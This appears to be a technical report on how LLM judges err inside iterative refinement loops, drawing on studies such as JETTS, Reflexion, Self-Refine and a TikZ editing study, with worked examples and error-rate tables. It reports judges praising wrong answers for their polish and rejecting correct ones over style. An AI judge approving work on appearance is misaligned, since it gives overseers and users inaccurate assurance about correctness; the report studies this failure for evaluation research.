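# False positives and false negatives in LLM judges that critique answers during iterative refinement

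## How a refinement loop uses a judge, and the two ways the judge can be wrong

A refinement loop is a program that checks a language model's answer and, if necessary, has the model rewrite it before a user sees it. The generator writes the answer, and the judge scores it and writes a critique explaining what is right or wrong with it. The generator and judge can be two models or one model in two roles. A rule in the program, called the gate, uses the judge's output to decide whether to accept the answer or send it back to the generator, which rewrites it using the critique. The judge then evaluates the new version. Each pass of judging and, where needed, rewriting is called a round, and most loops cap the number of rounds. Developers use these loops for code, mathematics, research briefs and the plans of software agents.

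The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, which ends the loop too early. A false negative is a right answer that the judge rejects or asks to have changed, which keeps the loop running, and the next rewrite may make the answer wrong.

### A loop in working code

Tzolov (2025), in *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI*, gives the full code of a small loop. Spring AI is a framework for adding language models to Java programs. In the example, a user asks for the current weather in Paris, Anthropic's model Claude writes an answer, and a separate model built for judging rates it from 1 to 4. The program returns the answer if it is rated 4. Otherwise, it adds the judge's feedback to the user's question, along with a request to repeat until the evaluation passes, and calls Claude again. The example allows 15 retries, so Claude can write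 up to 16 answers. If the last answer is also rated below 4, the program returns it anyway and logs a warning, but nothing in the answer marks it as a failure.

The retry message contains the latest feedback but neither the rejected answer nor the feedback from earlier rounds. Claude therefore writes a new answer using only the latest feedback rather than revising the old one, and any good passage in the old draft is lost unless Claude happens to produce it again.

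To give the judge errors to catch, Tzolov supplies a fake weather tool that picks at random from −125, 15 and −255 degrees. In the printed run, the tool first returns −255, and the judge rejects the answer as physically impossible. The tool then returns 15, and the judge accepts the answer as an "excellent response with realistic weather data". But the 15 was random too. The judge had only the question and the answer, with no weather service, so it could reject an absurd temperature but couldn't check whether a plausible one was correct. If Paris was at 4 degrees that day, the loop stopped on a wrong answer. The rating scale wouldn't have helped either, because its criteria for the top mark are relevance, directness, detail and completeness, and don't include truth.

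### How loops stop

A score threshold like Tzolov's is the simplest stopping rule. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) also used one in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, a study of edits to TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. Their judges gave scores from 0 to 1, and the loop stopped at a score of 1 or after five rounds.

Other loops stop on the wording of the critique. In an example from *Loop template workflow agent*, part of the documentation for ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents, the judge must reply with exactly "No major issues found." once a draft meets its criteria. A second model reads the reply and either rewrites the draft or calls a function that ends the loop. Because this second model is also following an instruction, it can make the wrong choice even when the judge was right. In the benchmark from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu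 and colleagues, 2025), the generator can read the critique and reply that no revision is needed.

A third rule has the judge compare the old answer with the new one side by side. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Refine-n-Judge*, a loop built at Meta to produce training data. If the judge prefers the new answer, that becomes the version to beat. Otherwise, the loop ends and keeps the old one. The loop is also capped at ten rounds in case the judge keeps preferring each new version. Rejection ends this loop, whereas it keeps Tzolov's program running. A judge that wrongly prefers the old answer stops the loop too early, and one that wrongly prefers the new answer replaces a good answer with a worse one, which the next round then tries to refine.

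Finally, the loop can run out of rounds. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a grading loop, sold to developers, that allows 3 rounds by default and 20 at most. The loop reports "satisfied" and "max_iterations_reached" as separate results. Logs should keep them separate too, because an answer returned when the rounds run out has never passed the judge.

### Where the design came from, and who does the judging

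Two papers from March 2023 set the pattern for refinement loops. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work among an Actor that produces the answer, an Evaluator that scores it and a Self-Reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. Both methods assume that answers improve over rounds of feedback (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*). Later studies disputed that assumption for models that receive no feedback except their own.

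Designs differ in how separate the judge is from the generator. Cayir and colleagues follow *Self-Refine* and use one model for both roles. Anthropic's loop also uses one model, but the judge starts with an empty context and sees the finished work and a rubric, not the generator's reasoning. Tzolov uses two different models to avoid a model's preference for its own writing, which he calls "narcissistic bias" in his code.

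A fresh context keeps the judge from simply following the argument that misled the generator. It presumably doesn't correct a false belief in the model itself, since both roles would share it. It is hard to tell from the published figures how much separation helps on its own. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports up to 10 points more task success with its grading loop than with a standard prompting loop, but the grading loop adds a written rubric as well as a separate judge. In the TikZ study, the open model Qwen3-VL made more perfect edits with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its judge than when it judged itself. Gemini was also a much stronger model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation either.

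### The verdict and the guidance

The judge decides whether the loop continues and gives the generator guidance on what to change. Reux and colleagues recommend evaluating the verdict and the guidance independently, because a judge can be "a good scorer but a poor guide", or the reverse. In one of their examples, a user wants the teeth removed from a drawing of a shark, and the generator removes the fins. If the judge rejects the edit but criticizes the shape of the tail, the verdict is right but the critique is useless, and the next round will probably damage the tail.

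*Self-Refine* contains evidence of failure at both jobs. On math word problems, the early 2023 version of ChatGPT got 74.8% right by itself and 75.0% with the loop, which is almost no gain. In 94% of cases, its feedback was that everything looked good. If that figure covers the same answers, ChatGPT criticized at most 6 in 100 while about 25 in 100 were wrong, so it must have passed at least three-quarters of its own wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the model could correct some of them, and the gain rose to more than 5 percentage points.

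Madaan and colleagues examined the guidance in 70 cases from mathematics and code optimisation, half of them successes and half failures. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. In the remaining 6%, about two cases, the feedback was good but the generator applied it incorrectly. In a third of the successes, the generator fixed the answer even though the feedback was partly wrong.

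The TikZ study comes closest to separating the judge's two jobs by experiment. One of its artificial judges gave only a score, based on comparing each picture with pictures that people had already marked as perfect. With Gemini as the generator, this judge produced the best result of any, raising the number of perfect edits out of 100 from around 75 to as many as 85. Qwen, which started at 20 to 24, gained only 2 from the score alone but 11 to 20 from judges that wrote feedback. The stronger generator therefore benefited mostly from an accurate signal of when to stop, while the weaker one needed advice on what to change. Judges in ordinary use have no correct answers to compare with, so the 85 is better treated as an estimate of how much accurate stopping can help than as a result to expect.

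### Four outcomes of a verdict

Leaving the guidance aside, and assuming a gate that stops when the judge accepts, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | True positive: the loop stops and returns a right answer. | False negative: the loop continues on a finished answer. The rewrite costs time and may spoil it. |
| **Answer is wrong** | False positive: the loop stops and returns a wrong answer. | True negative: the loop continues, and the rewrite may repair the answer. |

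The rows assume a standard of correctness separate from the judge's opinion, and choosing that standard takes care. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows a run of Anthropic's loop in which the generator writes a brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The second draft gave the charging company EVgo's net loss for 2024, $126.7 million, and cited an earnings press release. The judge rejected it because the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report. The third draft took the same figure from the right filing and passed. The rejection was a true negative under the rubric, but the generator was asked only for "named-operator economics", and by that standard it was arguably a false negative, since the number never changed. Reux and colleagues used human ratings from 1 to 5 as their standard and counted only a 5 as correct, so in their results a judge that accepts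 a nearly perfect drawing has made a false positive.

Many builders worry more about false positives because no later round can catch them, whereas after a false negative the judge checks again. Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives for roughly this reason. The judge in their programming experiments was a set of unit tests that the model had written for itself, and they hoped the model would notice when a test was faulty and leave its code alone. Nowicki and Bhat similarly write that a judge that is too strict adds a loop, while one that is too lenient leaves the bad version in place.

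That reasoning holds only if right answers survive rewriting, and there is good evidence that they often don't. Shinn and colleagues themselves ran a version of their loop without the tests, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The model had no way to finish early, so it kept editing, and accuracy fell to 52%, compared with 60% for the same model without a loop. Reux and colleagues tried a judge that always replied that the edit had not been applied, which is a false negative on every right answer. Gemini did worse with this judge, and they attribute this partly to the risk of degrading drawings that were already correct.

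The main results of *Reflexion* support the same conclusion. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the loop scored 77.1%, while GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%. Unless this difference is just variation between runs, the tests must have rejected some correct programs that the loop then broke by rewriting them. Shinn and colleagues instead blame false positives, but a false positive on a first draft only leaves a wrong program wrong, so it can't lower the score below what the model gets without a loop.

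Wu and colleagues describe how the errors combine when the judge rejects a valid plan, the rewrite breaks it, and the judge accepts the broken version. In a log this looks like success, because a rejected draft is followed by an accepted one. They therefore separate the judge's two error rates from two properties of the rewriting. The repair rate is the chance that a rewrite turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the damage rate is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If the damage rate is near zero, a false negative only wastes time and money, but otherwise it can cause the loop to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

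### The same words with the opposite meaning

In this report, "positive" always means that the judge accepted an answer as good. Papers on error detection and monitoring often use the word the opposite way, to mean that a fault was flagged. A flag on sound work is therefore a "false positive" in those papers but a false negative here. A reader who takes a rate from such a paper without swapping the names will make a judge more lenient when it should be stricter, or the reverse.

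Papers also use different denominators for these error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Shinn and colleagues report 16% false positives and 59% false negatives for the tests that judge programs on MBPP, but their 16% is the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, and their 59% is the share of *rejected* programs that were right. Suppose those shares held for 100 first attempts, 80 of them right. Then 84 programs passed the tests, about 13 of them wrong, and 16 failed, about 9 of them right. The tests would have accepted 13 of the 20 wrong programs and rejected 9 of the 80 right ones, for an FPR of about 67% and an FNR of about 12%. By these rates, the tests' main fault is that they accept wrong programs, although the published percentages make them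 look too harsh.

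## What the two errors look like in real critiques

Someone debugging a refinement loop reads the critiques, so it helps to know what a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection look like in a log. Zhou and colleagues print a full example of each from JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling), a benchmark they built at Salesforce and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They also report the accuracy of every combination of judge, generator and dataset, which shows how the critiques affected the answers.

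### The refinement test in JETTS

In critique-based refinement, one of the three JETTS tasks, the judge writes a critique and the generator rewrites its answer. In the other two, the judge only chooses between answers, either finished ones (reranking) or partial ones that the generator is still writing. Only six of the benchmark's ten judges can both score a single answer and explain the score, so only those six took part in refinement. They are Salesforce's SFR-Judge in three sizes (8, 12 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Prometheus 2 (7B and 8x7B) and Themis (8B). All six are open models that their developers trained further for judging. The generators were Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 at 32B and 72B.

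The eight datasets cover mathematics (GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, and CHAMP), programming (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench) and instruction following (IFEval and AlpacaEval). All except AlpacaEval have some test of whether an answer is right. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own, so "false positive" and "false negative" apply only loosely.

For each question, the generator wrote a first answer, and the judge gave it a score and a critique. The generator then received the question, its answer, the score and the critique, and could rewrite the answer up to nine times. At the end, the judge ranked all the versions and picked one.

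In JETTS, this loop stops when the generator outputs "No revision needed." Its instructions are to follow the judge's recommendation, and to output that phrase if the judge "does not identify any area of improvement". They set no threshold for the score, so acceptance depends on whether the generator finds anything to fix in the critique. An answer with full marks and one mild suggestion can go back for rewriting, and an answer with a poor score but no named fault can end the loop.

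### A wrong answer that the judge praised

The false positive comes from a MATH problem about a 5×5 grid with a black square at its centre. The task is to count the squares, of any size from 1×1 to 5×5, that contain the black one. Qwen 72B counted one square of size 1×1, four of size 2×2, four of size 3×3, four of size 4×4 and one of size 5×5, and answered 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 14. The 3×3 count is wrong because a 3×3 square fits into the grid in nine positions, three across by three down, and covers the centre in all of them. The right sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 19.

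SFR-Judge 70B's four-sentence critique praised this answer's format and clear steps, called the explanation and calculations "concise and easy to follow", and stated that the answer "accurately counts the number of squares of each size". It suggested no improvements, so the refinement loop ended in its first round with the wrong answer.

The critique doesn't mention the 3×3 squares or any number, although a person skimming the log could easily believe that the judge had checked the count. The same four sentences would fit almost any answer that lists squares by size. The addition is the only arithmetic the judge was right to approve, since 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 does make 14. A judge that recounted from the smallest size upwards would have found the error at the third step.

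The answer contained a clue, since Qwen justified its four 3×3 squares with the same sentence it had used for the 2×2 squares, changing only the size.

### A right answer that the judge kept criticising

The false negative occurred on a geometry problem, also from MATH. The sine of angle RPQ is 7/25, and the problem asks for the cosine of angle RPS, which together with RPQ makes a straight line. Llama 8B reached the correct answer, −24/25, in nine steps. SFR-Judge 70B agreed that the answer was accurate and said it was harmless and "does not contain any unnecessary information", but then criticized it because it "contains more steps than necessary". That gave the generator something to fix, and it rewrote the answer in rounds 1 through 6.

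The complaint is hard to reconcile with the praise just before it, and it has no bearing on whether −24/25 is right. The generator can respond only by shortening a correct derivation, which risks removing a necessary step. Zhou and colleagues report that this kind of rewriting can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The solution did have flaws, though, which the judge missed. Step 8 correctly calls RPS the supplement of RPQ, which makes it 180° − θ, but then cites the identity for cos(θ + 180°). Both expressions equal −cos θ, so the slip doesn't change the answer. Step 7 takes a positive square root without saying that RPQ is acute, which the reference solution does say. If a builder wants sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer, sending this draft back was defensible, but the judge gave the wrong reason. Revising the draft in response to "too many steps" would not require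 correcting the identity.

Both critiques closely resemble the judge's own instructions. The first criterion in SFR-Judge's instructions is whether the answer "precisely" carries out the request. The instructions then mention helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness, and forbid giving more or less than requested. Both critiques begin with the claim that the answer precisely executes the instruction, and the second then covers accuracy, harmlessness and length, in that order. When a critique follows its rubric this closely and contains nothing specific to the problem, its remark about accuracy is weak evidence that the judge checked anything.

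Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 critiques with the answers they were about, and these were the two main faults they found. The judge gave wrong answers high scores for being pleasant to read, or it held small matters of style against right ones. (Why judges do either, and what helps, needs more evidence than two transcripts.)

### What the critiques did to accuracy

To score a judge on refinement, Zhou and colleagues compare the loop with two cheaper or simpler choices. Call the accuracy of the version that the judge picks at the end of the loop R. Call the accuracy of the first answer F. And call S the accuracy when the same judge picks from ten answers that the generator wrote without any critique: the first answer plus nine fresh samples. Then

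effective improvement ratio = the smaller of R/F and R/S.

A ratio above 1 means that refinement beat both stopping at the first answer and making nine fresh attempts. The benchmark averages this ratio over all generators and datasets, and no judge's average reached 1. The last column below shows a less demanding comparison, the average of R/F alone over the same 32 combinations of generator and dataset. Its values are calculated from the published accuracies.

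| Judge | Effective improvement ratio | Average of R/F |
|---|---|---|
| Themis 8B | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.966 | 0.99 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.951 | 1.03 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.943 | 0.99 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.941 | 0.99 |

The two columns rank the judges differently because the effective ratio is lower for judges that are good at reranking. On MATH with Llama 8B as the generator, SFR-Judge 70B raised accuracy from 24.70% to 29.83% but got a ratio of only 0.813, because it reached 36.71% by reranking. Themis raised accuracy only to 26.36% but got 1.067, because its reranking reached only about 21%. A ratio below 1 therefore means that the loop wasn't the best use of the judge, though the refined answers may still be better than the first draft. Compared with the first draft, five of the judges made almost no difference on average and the largest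 one helped a little.

Those averages hide some large changes in both directions. The next table compares a bad case with a good one, both with Llama 8B as the generator.

| | MBPP+, SFR-Judge 12B | GSM8K, SFR-Judge 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 54.50% | 85.67% |
| Last version in the loop | 44.97% | 89.69% |
| Version the judge picks from the loop | 49.21% | 90.14% |
| Perfect selector choosing from the loop | 61.11% | 90.98% |
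| Judge picks from ten answers without critiques | 52.38% | 93.71% |

The task counts here are converted from percentages of the 378 programming tasks in MBPP+. Llama solved 206 tasks at the first attempt but only 170 by the end of the loop. At least one version was right for 231 tasks, so rewriting solved 25 tasks that the first attempt had missed, but 61 of the 231 ended on a wrong version. At least 36 of those 61 had started out right. A right first program can be lost only if the loop rewrites it, so unless the generator ignored its instructions, the judge found fault with at least 36 correct programs. Letting the judge choose among the versions at the end recovered only 16 tasks.

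On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, the refinement loop raised the number of right answers from 1,130 to 1,183. At least one version was right for 1,200 problems, and only 17 of those ended with a wrong answer. But the same judge got 1,236 right by reranking answers instead of critiquing them. Even taking the most common of the ten answers, with no judge, got 1,198 right.

The size of the judge seems to account for much of the contrast. On MBPP+, the 12B judge lowered the accuracy of the last version by 4.5 to 9.5 points across all four generators, and the 8B judge lowered it slightly more. With the 70B judge, the change was between −2.1 and +1.6 points. When the 70B judge critiqued Llama 8B's answers, the last version scored higher than the first on all eight datasets. Refinement with this pair also beat reranking on two of them, CHAMP and IFEval, though the margin on CHAMP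 was six problems out of 270. Someone with a small generator and a much larger judge therefore has some reason to expect a gain from critiques, but should try reranking on the same questions first.

Most loops in JETTS were short. Llama 8B rewrote more than the other generators, and its loops tended to either end almost immediately or run for all nine rounds. Even for Llama 8B, the judge most often chose the first answer as the final one, so it is worth keeping every version.

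### How often each error happened

Zhou and colleagues give no count of either error among the critiques they read, but their accuracy figures offer partial evidence. With SFR-Judge 8B and Qwen 32B on MATH, accuracy was 57.10% for the first answers, the last versions, and the versions the judge picked. A perfect selector would also have scored 57.10%, because 568 of the 1,324 problems started with a wrong answer and none of those had a right answer in any later version.

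Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge accepted those answers or the generator failed to repair them. But if the generator had rewritten even a modest share of the 568 wrong answers, a few should have become correct by chance. More likely, nearly every critique found nothing to fix, which would put the false positive rate close to 100%.

The same judge and generator behaved quite differently on MBPP+, where the number of correct programs fell from 285 to 261 out of 378, although 298 tasks had a correct version at some point. The same judge therefore accepted wrong mathematics and led the generator to break working code, so it would be a mistake to call it "strict" or "lenient" without naming the task.

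The reranking task gives more direct evidence of leniency. When judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5, they often gave a 4 or 5 to a large share of the ten, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score. Even a capable judge chooses worse as a result. When choosing among Llama 8B's answers to GSM8K, SFR-Judge 70B reached 93.71% by comparing answers in pairs but 88.33% by scoring them singly (averaged over ties for first place). A rubric that adds one point at a time did no better, at 86.51%. Its five points reward relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and polish, but none mentions correctness. A judge writing critiques in a loop usually has the same disadvantage, because it sees only one answer at a time.

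Zhou and colleagues tested whether telling SFR-Judge 8B to put correctness first would improve its results in the reranking task. For mathematics, they told it to consider first whether the solution and its logic were correct, and for code, whether the program did what the instruction required. Results got slightly worse on every mathematics and code dataset, though no difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that special prompts can't close the gap between judging chat and judging reasoning. That conclusion is broad for a test of one small judge, and the experiment tested choices between pairs of answers, not critiques. It does suggest that adding "check correctness" to a prompt won't help a judge that can't tell whether an answer is correct.

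### Whether newer judges make the same errors

The judges in JETTS date from 2024 and have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may differ for current models. No one appears to have repeated the refinement task with judges from 2025 or 2026. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce follow-up that shares four authors with JETTS, trained judges of 8 and 20 billion parameters on 2.5 million examples. The larger judge reranked MATH answers almost as well as a perfect selector. The follow-up tested these judges at reranking, at checking answers during training and as a base for a code judge, but not at guiding rewrites. Its training method also kept any sample in which the judge's final verdict was right, without checking the critique that led to it, so it did not select for good advice.

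*CompassJudger-2* (2025) tested how judges' critiques affected several generators' revisions of their answers to open-ended questions. All the generators improved with critiques from the CompassJudger-2 judge, while critiques from RISE-Judge, a rival 7B judge, often lowered their scores. Because open-ended questions have no agreed right answer, these results reflect the quality of guidance and can't be split into false positives and false negatives.

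*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) is the closest thing to a modern rerun. It counts both errors and follows up every rejection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. Three judges each reviewed all 100 answers without seeing the solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems. Gemini revised each rejected answer once.

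| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 7 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Llama accepted nearly every answer, in what Tanveer describes as "fluent, hedged prose". This is the same false positive seen in JETTS, whose judges are from the same generation of models as Llama. Gemini made the opposite error when it judged its own answers. It caught most of the wrong ones but rejected about a third of the right ones.

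Those rejections did less damage than they could have, because Gemini returned the same answer after 15 of the 18. In the other three cases, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A log that records only "rejected, then revised" would miss this difference, so it helps to record whether the answer changed. The protection also depends on the generator keeping its answer despite the rejection, so a loop that instructs it to follow the judge's recommendation, as JETTS did, may lose more right answers.

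The gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant and the gain with self-review was not, but 100 problems are too few to show that one judge beats the other. Some of the false positives occurred because the program could not parse 16 of the 100 reviews from gpt-oss-20b and treated each of those as an acceptance. In an earlier run, a provider's rate limit had cut off 29% of that judge's reviews, leaving empty text that also counted as approval. Tanveer shortened the input to fix this, so all three judges saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A builder who finds a run of accepted wrong answers should first check whether the judge's reviews are empty.

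In other recent work, the balance between the two errors looks more like that of gpt-oss-20b than that of Gemini judging itself. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, reports that 60 to 65% of the mistakes by its three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers, which is a share of all mistakes rather than a false positive rate. In competition mathematics, judges rejected some correct solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. The trigger was different in the JETTS transcript, where the judge understood the solution but disliked its length.

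Code judges make a similar range of errors. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) includes a manual analysis of mistakes by eight models. The most common reason for a false positive, at 37%, was that the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as a program's failure to check for null values when the task explicitly asked for it. As in JETTS, some false negatives came from complaints about matters other than correctness, but these were among the less common causes. Other false negatives occurred because judges objected to code elements they couldn't see, including parts of the standard Java library. In a few apparent false negatives, the judge had correctly rejected a wrong program that passed the tests, so someone should read the program before blaming the judge for such a rejection.

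Stronger judges also seem to write more convincing wrong rejections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines verdicts from recent models, including Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus, on tasks that include ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In 89% to 100% of the false positives on ARC, the judge adopted the rule proposed in the answer, went through the answer's own worked examples and never tested the rule on the grid held back for checking. When a judge wrongly rejected an ARC answer, it typically derived its own slightly incorrect rule and argued from that.

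When a judge accepts an answer, a reader of the log can check whether the critique contains any work that isn't already in the answer. The critique approving the grid count contains none, and neither do the ARC acceptances, even though they include worked examples. In the same study, Qwen3.5's correct verdicts almost always came with an independent derivation or check. When a judge rejects an answer, independent work is not enough to trust the verdict, because that work may be wrong. The reader has to follow the judge's derivation to the point where it departs from the answer's and decide which of the two is mistaken.

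In *Counsel* (2026), human annotators sorted judges' critiques of software agents into three groups: those that were "spot on", those that located the fault correctly but were poorly reasoned, and those that the judge should not have raised. A Qwen3 judge's critiques were spot on 43% of the time on DA-Code, a set of data-analysis tasks, and 63% on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests to a shop. The open model gpt-oss-120b, set to reason at length, scored 60% on DA-Code and 58% on τ-bench retail, and its critiques were worse when it reasoned briefly. A critique outside the "spot on" group isn't always a false negative, since a poorly reasoned one can still identify a real fault. On these figures, a generator that obeyed every critique would be acting on a bad reason or a non-existent fault roughly 40 to 60% of the time.

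## Why judges accept wrong answers, and what reduces it

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it checks how the work looks instead of redoing it, because it lacks the information needed to find the mistake, or because it has learned the same falsehood as the generator. Repeated revision also contributes, because the generator revises the answer to satisfy the judge, and the answer drifts toward whatever the judge overrates. Some remedies also make the judge reject more right answers, so a builder needs both the false positive and false negative rates to compare remedies.

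### Approving the look of the work

The critique that praised the wrong count in the 5×5 grid shows the first cause. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar cases from code review, where a judge and human experts scored codebases from 1 to 5. One service allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program. The expert gave it 1 for robustness, but the judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming. A library silently discarded every error and had production passwords written into its code. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. The judge had found the relevant code but misjudged what it did, so telling the judge to look harder probably wouldn't have helped.

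Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this leniency on difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps. The researchers then tested 29 judges. The rates below are derived from the two averages they publish for each judge.

| Judge | Wrong steps accepted (FPR) | Right steps rejected (FNR) |
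|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 2% |

The weakest judges marked nearly every step correct. Even a fairly strong open judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, approved a step that stated a general claim but proved it for only one input.

Strict marking explains part of these rates. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so a judge that catches the original mistake can still produce false positives by accepting the steps after it. This matters less when the judge acts as a gate, because it can reject a whole solution for one bad step. When one step marked wrong was enough to reject a solution, Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted about 41% of the flawed solutions and Llama about 84%.

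The judges' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this connection directly in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models. When GPT-4o had to pick the right answer from a pair, its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.78 on questions it could answer itself and 0.30 on questions it couldn't. All five judges agreed less with the experts on questions they couldn't answer. A judge is therefore least reliable on the questions that are hardest for it, and a generator that is a similar model is most likely to get those same questions wrong.

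LLM judges accepted wrong answers even in the first refinement loops. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write and judge plans for rearranging stacks of blocks. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted a plan or after 15 rounds. VAL, a program that checks plans exactly, determined which plans were valid. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems without a loop, 55 when it judged its own plans and 88 when VAL judged them. In the self-judged loop, GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans and rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones.

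Those counts give an FPR of 84%, but they cover only the final plans. Because the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a plan, this figure overstates how often GPT-4 accepted wrong plans. The loop produced an average of 3.48 plans per problem, or about 348 in all, and GPT-4 accepted 92 of them. If at least half of the other 256 were invalid, the FPR over all the plans was between 13% and 23%. Even so, 38 of the 92 accepted plans were wrong, because each rejection led to another plan that GPT-4 could wrongly accept.

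*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, found that the balance between the two errors depended on the task, as in JETTS. The judge made relatively few errors of either kind on the block puzzles and on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, but it rejected a very large share of right answers in the two other domains.

### Almost-right drawings in the TikZ study

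Reux and colleagues measured how lenient judges were inside working refinement loops. They ran 20 combinations of generator and judging method on 100 edits to TikZ drawings, three times each, with the score threshold of 1 and the limit of five rounds described earlier. Eight people rated the results, covering 3,907 distinct items, and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.898, where 1 is perfect agreement).

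The best ordinary judge was Gemini 3 Flash when it was given both the code and the images and Gemini also wrote the edits. At its best threshold, 71% of the edits it accepted were perfect (precision), and the other 29% were false positives. It accepted 95% of the perfect edits (recall), which gives an F1 score of 0.815.

An F1 of 0.815 is not much higher than a method can get by accepting every edit. Another method in the study divided each picture into its visual elements and ran coded checks on them. With Gemini's edits, it scored best at a threshold of zero, where it accepted everything and got an F1 of 0.751. That score implies that about 60% of the edits in that loop were perfect. If the share was similar in the best judge's loop, that judge accepted about 58% of the imperfect edits.

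Raising the threshold couldn't fix this. The best threshold for the ordinary judges was already at or just below the top score, because many imperfect drawings received full marks. Reux and colleagues had asked for scores out of 100 after noticing that models gave perfect scores more often on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried breaking each instruction into separate properties and letting Gemini write code to inspect the picture. Neither method beat the simpler judge, and checking properties lowered precision to 65%.

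Gemini's scores also followed human ratings more closely on Qwen's drawings (a Kendall correlation of 0.765) than on its own (0.448). The drop is probably due in part to smaller differences among Gemini's drawings, most of which were good. But as a generator improves, its remaining mistakes also become harder for the judge to rank.

The false positives ended refinement early, which mattered most for the stronger generator. The study's abstract reports that Gemini gained 5 perfect edits from feedback, but the detailed results show a gain of at most 2 with an ordinary judge. Both gains are small compared with the roughly 10 it gained with the artificial judge described earlier.

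The researchers examined 138 rounds by hand to see why some feedback failed. The successful feedback located every fault, specified what to change and kept to the user's instruction. Correct but vague feedback often did not improve the drawing. Sometimes Qwen responded by changing only comments or formatting, which left the drawing unchanged.

### Checking without the evidence

Unlike the TikZ judges, many judges can't compare the instruction with the result. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a system that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and then answered that its sources didn't give one, although a passage it had retrieved gave $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that was given only the answer approved it three times out of three, since declining to guess looks like good behaviour. The same judge rejected the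 answer when it was also given the passages.

The researchers then tested this difference in refinement loops. A "blind" judge and an "informed" judge used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same prompt, but only the informed judge was given the material that the answer had to be consistent with. The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, and the first task also used Qwen3 14B. Each generator revised its answer once, and a program scored the result.

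The information withheld from the blind judge depended on the task. On IFEval, where instructions contain constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, the judge received only the response. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, it received the worked solution without the problem. On HaluEval, a set of factual questions, it received the question and answer but not the supporting text, which is the closest of the three setups to ordinary practice.

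| | IFEval: constraints met | HaluEval: answers right | GSM8K: solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
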